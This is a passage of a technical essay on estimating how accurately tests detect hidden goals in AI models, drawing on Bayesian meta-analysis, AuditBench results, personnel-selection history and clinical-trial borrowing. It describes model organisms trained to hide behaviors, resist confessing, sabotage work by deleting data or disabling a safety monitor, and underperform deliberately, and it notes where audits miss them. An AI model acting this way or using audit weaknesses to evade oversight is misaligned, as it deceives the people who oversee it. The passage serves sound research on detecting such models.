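Validating more tests would narrow the interval for the family's center toward a point, but the interval for a new test would stay wide. Even if hundreds of validated tests had the same center and spread, a new one would have an 80% interval of 0.23 to 0.91. A test from a family with no validated tests is more uncertain, because the family's center is also unknown. If family centers have a spread *ω* of 1 around the same average, the test's 80% interval would be 0.16 to 0.94.

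MetaBayesDTA, medical software that Cerullo, Sutton and colleagues (2022) built for people who don't program, displays both kinds of uncertainty. It draws one region for a test's average accuracy and another for the accuracy to expect in a new study. In their example, 13 studies of a dementia questionnaire put its average sensitivity at 91%, with a 95% interval of 85% to 95%. That interval describes the average across studies, so the questionnaire's sensitivity in a new clinic could fall outside it.

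### Most of the lost weight comes from false positives

The likelihood ratio for a single result depends on the expected values of *s* and *f*. The width of the predictive distribution for *s* makes little difference, because a new test could turn out either much better or much worse. The distribution's mean is 58.5%, compared with 62.7% at the center of the family.

The difference is much larger for *f*, where beliefs are lopsided, as they were in the experts' estimates. The center for *f* in the table is 7.8%, but the predictive mean is 15.8%. An evaluator who used the two centers would get a likelihood ratio of 8.1 for a positive result, which would raise a starting probability of 2% to 14%. The predictive means give a ratio of 3.7, which would raise it to 7%. Most of the difference comes from the chance that the new test resembles test B, which flags 40% of models without the goal.

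The model should also treat *s* and *f* jointly. The standard medical approach gives each test a pair of log-odds from a two-dimensional normal distribution:

$$\big(\text{logit}(s_k),\ \text{logit}(f_k)\big)\sim N\big((\mu_s,\mu_f),\ \Sigma\big)$$

The matrix Σ contains the spread of each rate and the correlation between them. The correlation is often positive, because a looser threshold raises both rates. The correlation doesn't affect the ratio for a single result from a wholly unvalidated test, because that ratio depends only on the two means, but it matters once the evaluator has measured one of the rates.

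Often that will be *f*, because developers can run a test on ordinary models more cheaply than they can train organisms. The correlation in the table is 0.55, so if the evaluator finds that a new test has a false-positive rate of 2%, the center of the distribution for its sensitivity falls from 63% to 43%. The low false-positive rate is still good overall, but a cautious threshold probably accounts for some of it. But a correlation estimated from five tests is very rough. Cerullo and colleagues' default starting distribution for the correlation has a 95% range of −0.8 to 0.8, and five tests would not narrow that range much.

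For tests that need a cutoff, Derezea and colleagues assume that the log-odds of a positive result fall linearly with the logarithm of the cutoff. Their model can then use every cutoff a study reports instead of only the most common one. For goal tests, this would let an evaluator pool results from laboratories that chose different cutoffs.

### Measuring how much the family contributes

One measure of borrowing is 1 − *w*, the share of a test's estimate that comes from the family. It was 37% for the test that caught 9 of 10 organisms and 6% for the one that caught 90 of 100. For an unvalidated test it is always 100%, so the measure doesn't distinguish a helpful family from a useless one.

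A more useful figure is the number of model organisms that would provide as much information about the new test as the family does. The evaluator calculates it by finding the beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the predictive distribution and adding its two parameters. For the five sensitivities in the table, the sum is about two, so validating those five tests provided about as much information as trying the new one on two organisms. If the five sensitivities had been 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, with almost the same average, the sum would be about 20.

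Ghosh and colleagues measure borrowing by its effect on accuracy. They compare the expected error of a model that estimates a shared center with that of a model that shrinks every group toward a fixed value, zero on the log-odds scale (a sensitivity of 50%). The shared center does better unless the groups are nearly independent. The break-even correlation is roughly one divided by the number of groups, so with many groups, even a weak correlation is enough. Their error is a total over groups that all have data, so a low total doesn't guarantee a good prediction for a test with no data.

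### What AuditBench measured

AuditBench provides real results to borrow from. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behavior through either example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that contained no confession or by a method that also penalized confessions. This gave four training combinations for each behavior, or 56 models in total.

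An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, chatted with each model to try to identify its behavior. The agent had either no extra tool or one of 12, for a total of 13 configurations. It could then submit up to ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another model graded any of them as capturing the true behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and configuration.

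| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the target's answer. The scaffolded versions use a second model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and return all the replies. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations along a direction that separates honest from deceptive answers.

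Each tool was run 896 times, but these runs provide much less information than runs on 896 separate model organisms would, because each model was used for 16 of them and each behavior appears in only four models. Entering 896 as $n_k$ would make the sampling variance far too small.

### Which grouping predicts success

To borrow from these results, an evaluator has to decide which tools to group together. Grouping them by mechanism works badly in AuditBench, although it is the obvious choice because a test's mechanism is what makes it plausible.

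| Held fixed | Varied | Range of success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (text completion) | Scaffolding | about 35% to 58% |
| Scaffolding (present) | Mechanism | 52% to 58% |
| Tool (none) | Behavior (deferring to users, or protecting animals) | 27% to 94% |
| Average over tools | How the target was trained | 22% to 51% |

If the evaluator groups the three sampling tools by mechanism, the two versions of each tool differ with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in log-odds. Grouping them by whether they have scaffolding reduces the standard deviation within each group to 0.14 or less. This seems to be because the agent used the unscaffolded tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never called the tool. The success rate with an unscaffolded tool is therefore largely the agent's success rate without any tool.

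It is still easy to put too much trust in a family of three tools. The predictive distribution from the scaffolded tools gives an 80% range of 47% to 61% for the agent's success rate with a new member. Petri could reasonably be counted as a member, because it also uses a second model to generate many varied conversations, but the agent succeeded in only 30.9% of runs with Petri's transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that Petri's default scenarios mostly involve high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and were not meant to cover every kind of behavior.

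Predictions can also be too low. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, later trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviors, using models with known behaviors as examples. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this adapter. Because the adapter needs access to the target's weights, an evaluator might have grouped it with the tools that read or alter activations and predicted a lower rate, since the best of those tools reached only 44% in the same comparison. The next-best tool of any kind reached 53%. The adapter's lead may be small, though, because AuditBench's corrected results, for which Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some faulty models, put scaffolded text completion at 58.0%.

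The target's training affects success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the success rate was 51.3% on models that learned from documents and were trained against confessing only by imitation. It was 22.2% on models that learned from conversations and were penalized for confessing. On the harder models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than using no tool, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points.

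These effects also interact. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on the others. A hierarchical model can represent this by adding a term for the training method and another for its interaction with the test, as Derezea and colleagues do for medical studies. But the evaluator then has to decide which training method the target most resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows this for frontier models, and they recommend validating tools on many types of model. An evaluator who borrows from AuditBench for a frontier model should keep the whole range, including the 22%.

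### No clean models, so no false-positive rate

Because AuditBench has no clean models, its success rates can't be used to estimate *f*. The agent also learns from its instructions that each model has a planted behavior. Since it expects one and can make ten guesses, it would probably report one in a clean model too.

For a specified goal, *f* is how often one of the ten guesses matches that goal when the model doesn't have it. This rate could vary a lot between goals. If the agent named sycophancy for 30% of models without it, an illustrative 58% sensitivity would give a positive result a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If it named a secret loyalty to Russia for only 2% of models without one, the same sensitivity would give a ratio of 29. Some tools seem to produce many false leads. Models under honesty steering often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these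 admissions.

Existing runs could supply some of the missing numbers. Each behavior is present in four of the models and absent from 52, so researchers could count how often the guesses about those 52 wrongly name it. Shenoy and colleagues made a similar comparison when they applied their adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to underperform deliberately. The models' answers mentioned deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without the behavior. The ratio for a single answer is therefore about 2.1, but many answers from two models are much weaker evidence about the test than answers from many models would be. The comparison models also had other planted behaviors, and a model without any might produce more or fewer false alarms.

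Matched controls can show that an apparently successful method deserves no weight. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. The team also trained a control for each model, then tried five prefilling attacks and five that asked the model to play another character. A judge checked 100 answers per attack from each model and each control, and found the hidden behavior at indistinguishable rates in the two groups.

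So *s* was about equal to *f*, and a positive result from any of these attacks would have a weight near zero. Scaffolded prefilling succeeded in 51.6% of AuditBench runs. The two procedures differ, since the AuditBench agent could follow up on what it saw, but an evaluator who borrowed only that success rate would have missed the possibility that a positive result might have almost no weight.

Kane and colleagues then used a test that did separate each model from its control. They briefly fine-tuned a small share of each model's parameters on open examples of the behavior and measured how quickly the behavior spread. Models that already had the hidden behavior picked it up faster than the controls. Because the study included controls, it provides evidence about both rates, though a future user would still have to choose how large a difference counts as positive.

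### Revising a borrowed estimate with a small study

A borrowed estimate is only a starting point, and testing even a handful of models with known goals can change it. In a study Anthropic ran in January 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor the model was supposed to fix. They called these saboteurs overt because the training did not teach them to evade an audit. They then gave the three saboteurs and two benign models to a researcher who did not know which were which.

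Petri first produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model from about 700 starting scenarios. The researcher, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to read the reports and any transcripts that looked suspicious. He gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model less than 50%. If a probability above 50% counts as positive, he classified all five models correctly.

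To use this result, an evaluator can start with beta distributions for the two rates. Suppose similar audits suggest Beta(6,4) for *s* and Beta(2,8) for *f*, with means of 0.6 and 0.2. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is then 3.0. Each positive adds 1 to the first parameter of the relevant distribution, and each negative adds 1 to the second. If the test flags three saboteurs and clears two benign models, the distributions become Beta(9,4) for *s* and Beta(2,10) for *f*.

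| Illustrative calculation | E[*s*] | E[*f*] | Ratio for a positive | Ratio for a negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the study | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Researcher with Petri: all five right | 0.69 | 0.17 | 4.2 | 0.37 |
| Same, but with one benign model flagged | 0.69 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.41 |
| Petri alone: one saboteur found, no false alarms | 0.54 | 0.17 | 3.2 | 0.55 |

A perfect score on five models raises the ratio only from 3.0 to 4.2, so a positive result would raise a 2% starting probability to 7.8% instead of 5.8%. The table also shows that the ratio would have fallen below its starting value if the researcher had judged one benign model slightly more likely than not to be a saboteur. That mistake was plausible, because both benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models and raised some red flags.

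The two benign models raised the ratio slightly more than the three saboteurs did. The benign models alone would have raised it to 3.6, and the saboteurs alone to 3.5. If Anthropic had used five benign models and the researcher had cleared them all, the ratio would have been 4.5, compared with 3.7 for five saboteurs, all caught. But saboteurs are more useful to an evaluator who wants to give weight to negative results. Catching five would have lowered the ratio for a negative to 0.33, compared with 0.46 for clearing five benign models.

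How far a study moves the estimate also depends on how many models the starting distribution counts as. Beta(6,4) counts as ten, which is a lot to borrow. The family of five uneven tests described earlier counted as only about two. Starting from that family, catching three saboteurs would have raised the expected sensitivity from 58% to about 84%.

Petri's own summary and average scores identified only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. For the other two, the transcripts contained clear sabotage and explicit statements of intent, and Petri's scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected this. This evidence was lost when Petri summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behavior. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As in AuditBench, the tool's success depended heavily on who or what interpreted its output. Audits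 with a human reader are therefore a poor basis for estimating the sensitivity of automated audits.

Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have caught all three saboteurs unaided if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had much lower misalignment scores. Petri's detection rate of one in three is therefore partly a result of which benign models they chose for the comparison.

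This study covers only saboteurs with no training in concealment, so an evaluator worried about a model that hides its goal needs to adjust for the difference. The hierarchical model can do this by treating sensitivity to overt sabotage and sensitivity to concealed sabotage as two related quantities. Suppose both start at 60% with the same spread, and their log-odds have an illustrative correlation of 0.5. The study then raises the expected sensitivity to overt sabotage to 69%, but raises the expected sensitivity to concealed sabotage only to about 65%. Nobody has measured the correlation, and if it were zero, the estimate for concealed sabotage would stay at 60%.

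## Which validated tests are similar enough to borrow from

The hierarchical model assumes that the new test belongs to the same family as the validated ones. The new test has no results to compare with theirs, so data cannot confirm the assumption, and the evaluator has to argue for it on other grounds.

### What exchangeability requires

Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ be the accuracies of the validated tests and the new one. They are exchangeable for an evaluator if swapping the tests' labels would leave the evaluator's beliefs unchanged. In symbols, for every reordering $i_1,\dots,i_n$ of the labels,

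$$P(\theta_1\le x_1,\dots,\theta_n\le x_n)=P(\theta_{i_1}\le x_1,\dots,\theta_{i_n}\le x_n)$$

Tests are exchangeable only if the evaluator expects the same accuracy from each one and every pair is equally closely related. Suppose one engineer wrote tests A and B from the same template and other people wrote the rest. The evaluator may expect all of them to be equally accurate, but they are not exchangeable, because A's results would be better evidence about B than about the others.

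If the evaluator would say the same of any number of further tests, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows that the accuracies behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution, which the hierarchical model estimates.

Exchangeability depends on what the evaluator knows, so tests with sensitivities of 90% and 20% can be exchangeable for someone who can't tell which is which. It fails once the evaluator knows something that predicts accuracy, for instance that the new test's scenario is unusually easy to recognize as a test. The evaluator can then borrow only from tests that share that feature, or add the feature to the model as a predictor. Either way, fewer tests bear directly on the new one, and none will if the evaluator requires a perfect match.

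### Borrowing across tests and across models

An evaluator who uses validated tests to judge an unvalidated one borrows twice. The first step goes from the validated tests to the new test, as it would perform on model organisms. The second goes from model organisms to the target. A validated test needs only the second step. In log-odds, the new test's sensitivity on models like the target is

$$\text{logit}(s)=\mu+a+b$$

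where *μ* is the family's center, *a* is the new test's difference from that center, and *b* is the difference between the test's performance on the target and on organisms.

In the last section's illustrative family, the 80% interval for a new test's sensitivity was 23% to 91%, assuming that the center and spread were known exactly and that *b* was zero. If *b* averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, the interval widens to 16% to 94%. If *b* averages −1 instead, because the target hides its goal better than the organisms do, the median sensitivity drops from 63% to 38%. Validating more tests on the same organisms would improve the estimate of *μ* but not of *b*.

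### Validity generalization in personnel selection

Employers have the longest experience with the first step. They measure a test's validity by the correlation between people's scores and their later job performance. From about 1925 into the 1970s, personnel psychologists believed in situational specificity, the theory that a test might predict performance in a job at one company but not in an apparently identical job at another. They attributed this to differences between jobs that were too subtle to detect by studying the work, so they thought every employer needed its own validation study.

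The psychologists Schmidt and Hunter challenged this theory in 1977. They argued that much of the variation between studies was a statistical artifact and offered a Bayesian model for checking how much. Where little real variation remained, an employer could use the pooled validity in a new setting "without carrying out a validation study of any kind".

The main artifact was sampling error. If the true correlation is 0.20, a study of 30 workers has a standard error of about 0.18 and could easily produce a correlation anywhere from −0.15 to 0.55. DeGeest and Schmidt (2011), in *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology*, describe 16 studies of a clerical test, each with 30 to 323 workers. The correlations ran from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. Sampling error explained 98% of this variation, which left little to attribute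 to situational specificity. After a further correction for measurement error, the average correlation was 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so a seventeenth employer would have learned little from a small study of its own.

The validity of other selection methods was less uniform. Artifacts could not explain all the variation for job interviews, for example, so researchers compared structured interviews, which have standardized questions and scoring, with unstructured ones. Believers in situational specificity were therefore partly right that validity varied for real reasons, though some of those reasons were easier to find than they had supposed.

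Schmidt and Hunter's approach also relied on a correction for range restriction, which proved less sound. A company can observe job performance only among people it hires. If it hires the top half of scorers, the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.60 times that of all applicants, which lowers the correlation between scores and performance. The usual correction would raise the observed validity by 67%.

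About 80% of the studies, however, tested current employees, whom the company had almost always hired by some other method. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) showed that hiring by another method restricts the range of scores on the new test very little unless the two correlate strongly. The right correction usually raised the validity by less than 10%. But analysts could calculate corrections only from studies with applicants' scores, where restriction could be severe, and they applied those corrections to every study. An observed validity of 0.20 could become 0.33 when it should have become 0.22 at most.

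*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the revised averages with those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Standard deviation across settings | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Questionnaire on past experience, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
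| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.16 | −0.01 |

Some practitioners told Sackett and colleagues that they were relieved, because their own studies had never matched the published validities and they had wondered what they were doing wrong. An evaluator whose small trial of a goal test falls short of the borrowed estimate could also wrongly assume that the trial was flawed.

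The revision has critics. Oh, Le and Roth identified conditions in which range restriction matters even among current employees. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favor correction when the necessary information is available, which it seldom is in a meta-analysis. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still supports using these tests in hiring. Even a correct estimate can go out of date. An analysis of 113 studies from this century found a validity of 0.23 for cognitive tests, possibly because teamwork now matters more in many jobs than it did in the manufacturing work that dominated the older data.

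Sackett and colleagues also object to quoting averages alone. They would describe the validity of structured interviews as ".42, plus or minus .24". They still see value in a local study. A cautious employer might prefer the questionnaire, which has a lower average validity but a higher 10th percentile.

The clerical test shows that borrowing can work well when settings are alike. But personnel psychologists could establish this because they had many studies of real workers whose performance employers had rated. Evaluators have no comparable collection of frontier models known to have hidden goals, so they can't check whether goal tests are as uniform as the clerical test or as variable as interviews.

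### Which tests researchers choose to validate

The range corrections failed because the studies that supplied them were not a random sample of all studies. Validated goal tests are probably not a random sample of goal tests either. Researchers have more reason to spend money validating a test that did well in early trials, and more reason to publish if it succeeds. They also need model organisms to try the test on, which favors tests for goals that are easy to train into a model.

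Suppose half of all goal tests have a sensitivity of 80% and half have a sensitivity of 40%. Researchers can partly tell which are which, and they validate 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. The validated tests then have an average sensitivity of 72%, and the rest average 48%. If all the tests have a false-positive rate of 20%, an evaluator who borrowed the validated tests' average for an unvalidated test would give a positive result a likelihood ratio of 3.6 instead of 2.4. Validating more tests in the same way wouldn't correct the error.

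The bias can also run the other way. Researchers who propose a new test often run older ones for comparison and have little incentive to make them perform well. Newer tests may also improve on older ones, so a test could be unvalidated only because it is recent. The size of these effects for goal tests is unknown.

How much a lack of validation counts against a test depends on the reason for it. It is strong evidence against the test's accuracy if a team tried the test on two organisms and quietly dropped it, but weak evidence if validation requires a frontier-scale organism that nobody can afford to train.

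### How much results depend on the way organisms are made

The second step, from organisms to the target, would be safer if a test's accuracy depended only on the hidden behavior, not on how researchers planted it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training 61 organisms. They used two base models of about a billion parameters and three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military.

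The researchers planted each behavior in seven ways. In six, they trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents that reflect the behavior, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated text mixed in. In the seventh, which they consider more realistic, they added the behavior to data from the preference-training stage that one of the base models had gone through. They adjusted the training so that all versions with a given behavior displayed it about equally often. Differences in test results were therefore unlikely to come from some models displaying the behavior more than others.

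They then tried four tests that read activations. One used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its success varied widely between organisms with the same behavior, and the more realistic training gave its lowest or second-lowest score in essentially every group. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the behavior, the test and the base model. Shuffling the training data made little difference for the one behavior the researchers checked, so chance in training is an unlikely explanation.

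Szablewski and colleagues found an even larger drop when they fine-tuned clean models on conversations written by the existing organisms (distillation). The oracle identified the behavior in 41.1% of attempts on the original organisms and 16.3% on the distilled ones. If we assume, for illustration, a false-positive rate of 5% for both, the likelihood ratio for a positive result would fall from 8.2 to 3.3. The drop may have occurred because the original training text has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the activations, and the distilled models were not trained on that text. If so, the oracle was partly detecting the training method.

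A standard discount for unrealistic model organisms can't fix this. Mixing in unrelated text, which is meant to make training more realistic, substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and hardly changed it in four. AuditBench also found that success rates varied with the training method, but it did not match the models on how strongly they showed their behaviors.

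The tests also did better when they compared an organism with the model it came from. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no such natural reference, so an evaluator without one should borrow only from results obtained without one. The base models were also very small, and a preference for Italian food may be represented differently from an intention to deceive. The study shows that accuracy can depend heavily on the training method, but its percentages are weak evidence of how accurate the tests would be on frontier models.

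### Organisms that behave strangely in other ways

Training can also damage an organism in ways unrelated to the planted behavior. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, compared published organisms with the models they came from. Most organisms expressed much less consistent preferences, and many followed instructions less well, even when they scored about the same on a standard exam. One AuditBench model used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

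Some organisms also repeated their training documents. Of 18,584 answers from AuditBench models built on Qwen, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. The Arcadia team had a sample of 300 of these answers judged, and 41% were rated complete non sequiturs. About half of those described the model's hidden behavior as if it were an established fact.

One of AuditBench's creators replied that the Qwen models had been trained without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format, and that the main AuditBench results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought that only the drop in preference consistency pointed to a real problem, since a model trained to be poetic can be expected to follow instructions less exactly.

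The leaks matter most when deciding whether to borrow a result. A third commenter, whose team of independent researchers had built a tool that finds unusual completions by comparing an organism with a trusted model, reported that leaks are widespread in public organisms. The team said the tool gave auditors an average detection rate of 73% on AuditBench, better than any other tool evaluated. But the commenter warned that future deceptive models would not leak like this. An evaluator who applied the 73% to a frontier model would mostly be relying on the tool's ability to find fragments of synthetic documents.

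### Worst cases and natural cases

Only some model organisms are meant to resemble real models. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which researchers make as hard as possible to detect or correct; natural organisms, which come from small changes to a realistic training process; and constructed organisms, in which researchers produce the feared property by whatever means work, to study how such a model behaves.

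If an organism really is harder to catch than the target, a test's sensitivity on it is a minimum for its sensitivity on the target. Sensitivity on a natural organism is better treated as an estimate, which could be too high or too low. For constructed organisms, the post recommends building several by independent methods and putting more trust in behavior they share.

The post classifies AuditBench as worst-case, which would make its success rates cautious estimates, but an organism can be a worst case for one test and easy for another. Training against confession makes AuditBench models hard to interrogate, while leaked documents may make some of them easy to catch with text completion. A commenter argues that hoping an organism is harder than the real case is poor security practice, and that organisms can prove that a failure is possible but never that it is absent. The post's author replies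 that researchers should have good reasons to believe the organism is harder. For a goal test, those reasons would have to concern the specific step the test relies on.

### OpenAI's check against private data

Developers can sometimes check directly whether test results carry over to real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) did this for five OpenAI models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and had each model write a new final answer. A judge model counted instances of 19 kinds of unwanted behavior, and the researchers compared the rates with their best estimates from private ChatGPT traffic.

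On average, the predictions for the three newest models were wrong by a factor of about three. For all five models, 95% of predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The margin is wide, but the real rates varied over four orders of magnitude, and WildChat was two to three years old. WildChat also revealed a fault specific to GPT-5.1, which had learned to call its search tool as if it were a calculator. The fault appeared at a similar rate with WildChat and in actual use.

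Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories where use had changed most as in the others. These six concerned behavior typical of agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed work, whereas WildChat consists largely of short chats. An evaluator could have predicted this weakness from the content of the conversations alone.

A threefold error in a borrowed false-positive rate can change a likelihood ratio substantially. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 60% and a borrowed false-positive rate of 5%, which gives a positive result a ratio of 12. If the true false-positive rate is equally likely to be a third of that, the same, or three times as high, its expected value is 7.2% and the ratio is 8.3. Sheahan and Carroll measured how often visible behavior occurred, not how well tests detect hidden goals. Nobody can make the same comparison for sensitivity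 without real models known to have such goals.

### A robust mixture prior

An evaluator who only partly trusts a borrowed estimate can say so explicitly with a robust mixture prior. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, explains how it works for clinical trials that borrow data from earlier patients. The prior gives probability *w* to the borrowed distribution and 1 − *w* to a vague one. (This *w* is separate from the shrinkage factor in the hierarchical model.) For sensitivity,

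$$\pi(s)=w\,\text{Beta}(a,b)+(1-w)\,\text{Beta}(1,1)$$

Beta(1,1) is the flat distribution, which treats all sensitivities as equally likely. The steps for a goal test are:

1. Calculate the borrowed distributions for *s* and *f*, allowing for the difference between organisms and the target.
2. Choose the vague distributions to use if the borrowed ones don't apply.
3. Choose *w*, the probability that the borrowed ones do apply.
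4. Average the means, using *w* and 1 − *w*, to get E[*s*] and E[*f*], and divide as before.

We can reuse the illustrative Beta(6,4) and Beta(2,8) distributions from the last section, which have means of 0.6 and 0.2, and use a flat distribution as the vague alternative for each rate.

| *w* (illustrative) | E[*s*] | E[*f*] | Ratio for a positive | Ratio for a negative | Where a positive moves a 2% probability |
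|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full trust) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 5.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 2.6% |

Most of the loss again comes from *f*, because a flat distribution implies an average false-positive rate of 50%. The choice of vague distribution can therefore matter more than *w*. If the evaluator used Beta(1,4) for *f*, which is still wide but has a mean of 0.2, the ratio at *w* = 0.3 would be 2.65 instead of 1.3. That choice assumes false alarms are fairly uncommon even if the borrowed estimates are irrelevant, so the evaluator needs evidence for it, such as results from ordinary models.

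### Judging relevance before looking at results

When a new test has some data of its own, the mixture adjusts itself. Pan's formula compares how well each part of the prior predicted the data:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w\,L_B}{w\,L_B+(1-w)\,L_V}$$

Here $L_B$ and $L_V$ are the probabilities of the data under the borrowed and vague distributions. The illustrative *w* of 0.8 for sensitivity would rise to 0.86 if the new test detected four of five organisms, and fall to 0.40 if it detected none.

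Pan shows that this doesn't work as an automatic check on relevance. He simulated a trial with two possible outside sources of data, each recording a 37% response rate when the true rate among the trial's own control patients was 30%. In one source, the rate had drifted for no identifiable reason. In the other, the true rate was 30%, but the records were known to count a tenth of nonresponders as responders. Both sources have the same distribution of outcomes, so the formula treats them the same, although a researcher who knew about the recording error would have a good reason to reject the second.

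Pan therefore proposes to settle relevance first. Applied to a goal test, his five steps would run as follows.

1. Define the goal, the kind of target model, the evaluator's access to it and what counts as a positive.
2. Compare each validated test and its organisms with this definition, without considering whether the results agree.
3. Classify each source as qualified, repairable or not qualified.
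4. Use the qualified sources as they are, repair the repairable ones, and exclude the rest.
5. Apply the mixture prior to what remains.

Suppose a validated test counted any attempt to copy files as a positive, while the new test counts only completed copies. The evaluator can regrade the validated test's transcripts by the new rule if they still exist, but if only the final score survives, the test doesn't qualify as a source. Similarly, if most of the model organisms were trained on documents and the evaluator wants an even mix of training methods, the evaluator can reweight the results if they are available separately for each method, but not if there is only an overall average.

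Pan's simulations show how much each step reduces bias. The trial had 25 control patients of its own, and the largest outside source had 250. When that source wrongly recorded a fifth of non-responders as responders, pooling everything biased the estimated treatment effect by 12.1 percentage points. The mixture prior reduced the bias to 4.8 points, and excluding the source reduced it to 0.6. When the outside source differed only in its mix of patients, comparing similar patients reduced the bias from 1.94 points to 0.80.

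The method doesn't protect against differences that nobody has noticed. In one case an outside source passed the assessment even though its true response rate was half the trial's. In the mixture, *w* fell only from 0.50 to 0.45 on average, and the rate of false claims that the treatment worked reached 10%, four times the intended limit. Pan warns that qualification "does not certify exchangeability". He also hasn't tested whether different people would classify the same source the same way, which is a serious gap for goal tests because experts disagree about which differences matter.

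Fixing the classification in advance still helps because it stops the evaluator from choosing a family because of the answer it gives. In AuditBench, grouping the tools by mechanism gives quite different predictions for a new tool than grouping them by scaffolding, and someone who had already seen the target's result could defend either grouping.

### What the evaluator can't learn about *w*

If nobody has tried the new test on a model with a known goal, there are no data to predict, so $L_B$ and $L_V$ are both 1 and the formula returns the *w* the evaluator started with. More results from the validated tests would make the borrowed distribution more precise, but they can't show whether the new test belongs with them.

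If the same *w* covers both *s* and *f*, the result on the target shifts *w*, as in the earlier two-state example. With a *w* of 0.8 and a 2% starting probability of the goal, a positive result lowers *w* to 0.62. The likelihood ratio already includes this shift, so the evaluator should not recalculate the ratio with the lower *w*.

The evaluator could leave out each validated test in turn, predict its accuracy from the others, and use the share of successful predictions as *w*. That share applies to the new test only if the new test is exchangeable with the validated ones, which is the assumption in doubt. For example, if researchers chose to validate the more promising tests, those tests would all have an advantage that the new one lacks.

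An evaluator therefore has to choose *w* by judging how the new test and the target differ from the validated cases. An evaluator who can't settle on a number can instead calculate the value at which the decision would change. In the example with flat alternatives, a developer who would delay a release if the probability of the goal reached 4% should delay it after a positive result if *w* is above 0.73. Experts who disagree about whether *w* is 0.8 or 0.95 would still agree on the delay.

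## Inferring accuracy from agreement between tests

An evaluator who can't try a new test on models with known goals can still compare its results with those of other tests. Medical researchers often have to do this because many diseases have no error-free test. They infer the accuracy of several imperfect tests from how often the tests agree.

### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis assumes that patients are either diseased or healthy, but treats each patient's status as unknown. It then finds the share of diseased patients and the test error rates that best explain how often each combination of results occurs.

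For goal tests, let *g* be the prevalence, meaning the share of models that have the goal, and let $t_j$ be 1 if test *j* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The simplest version assumes that the tests' errors are independent once the model's true state is fixed. The probability of a combination of results from *J* tests is then

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_J)=g\prod_{j=1}^{J}s_j^{t_j}(1-s_j)^{1-t_j}+(1-g)\prod_{j=1}^{J}f_j^{t_j}(1-f_j)^{1-t_j}$$

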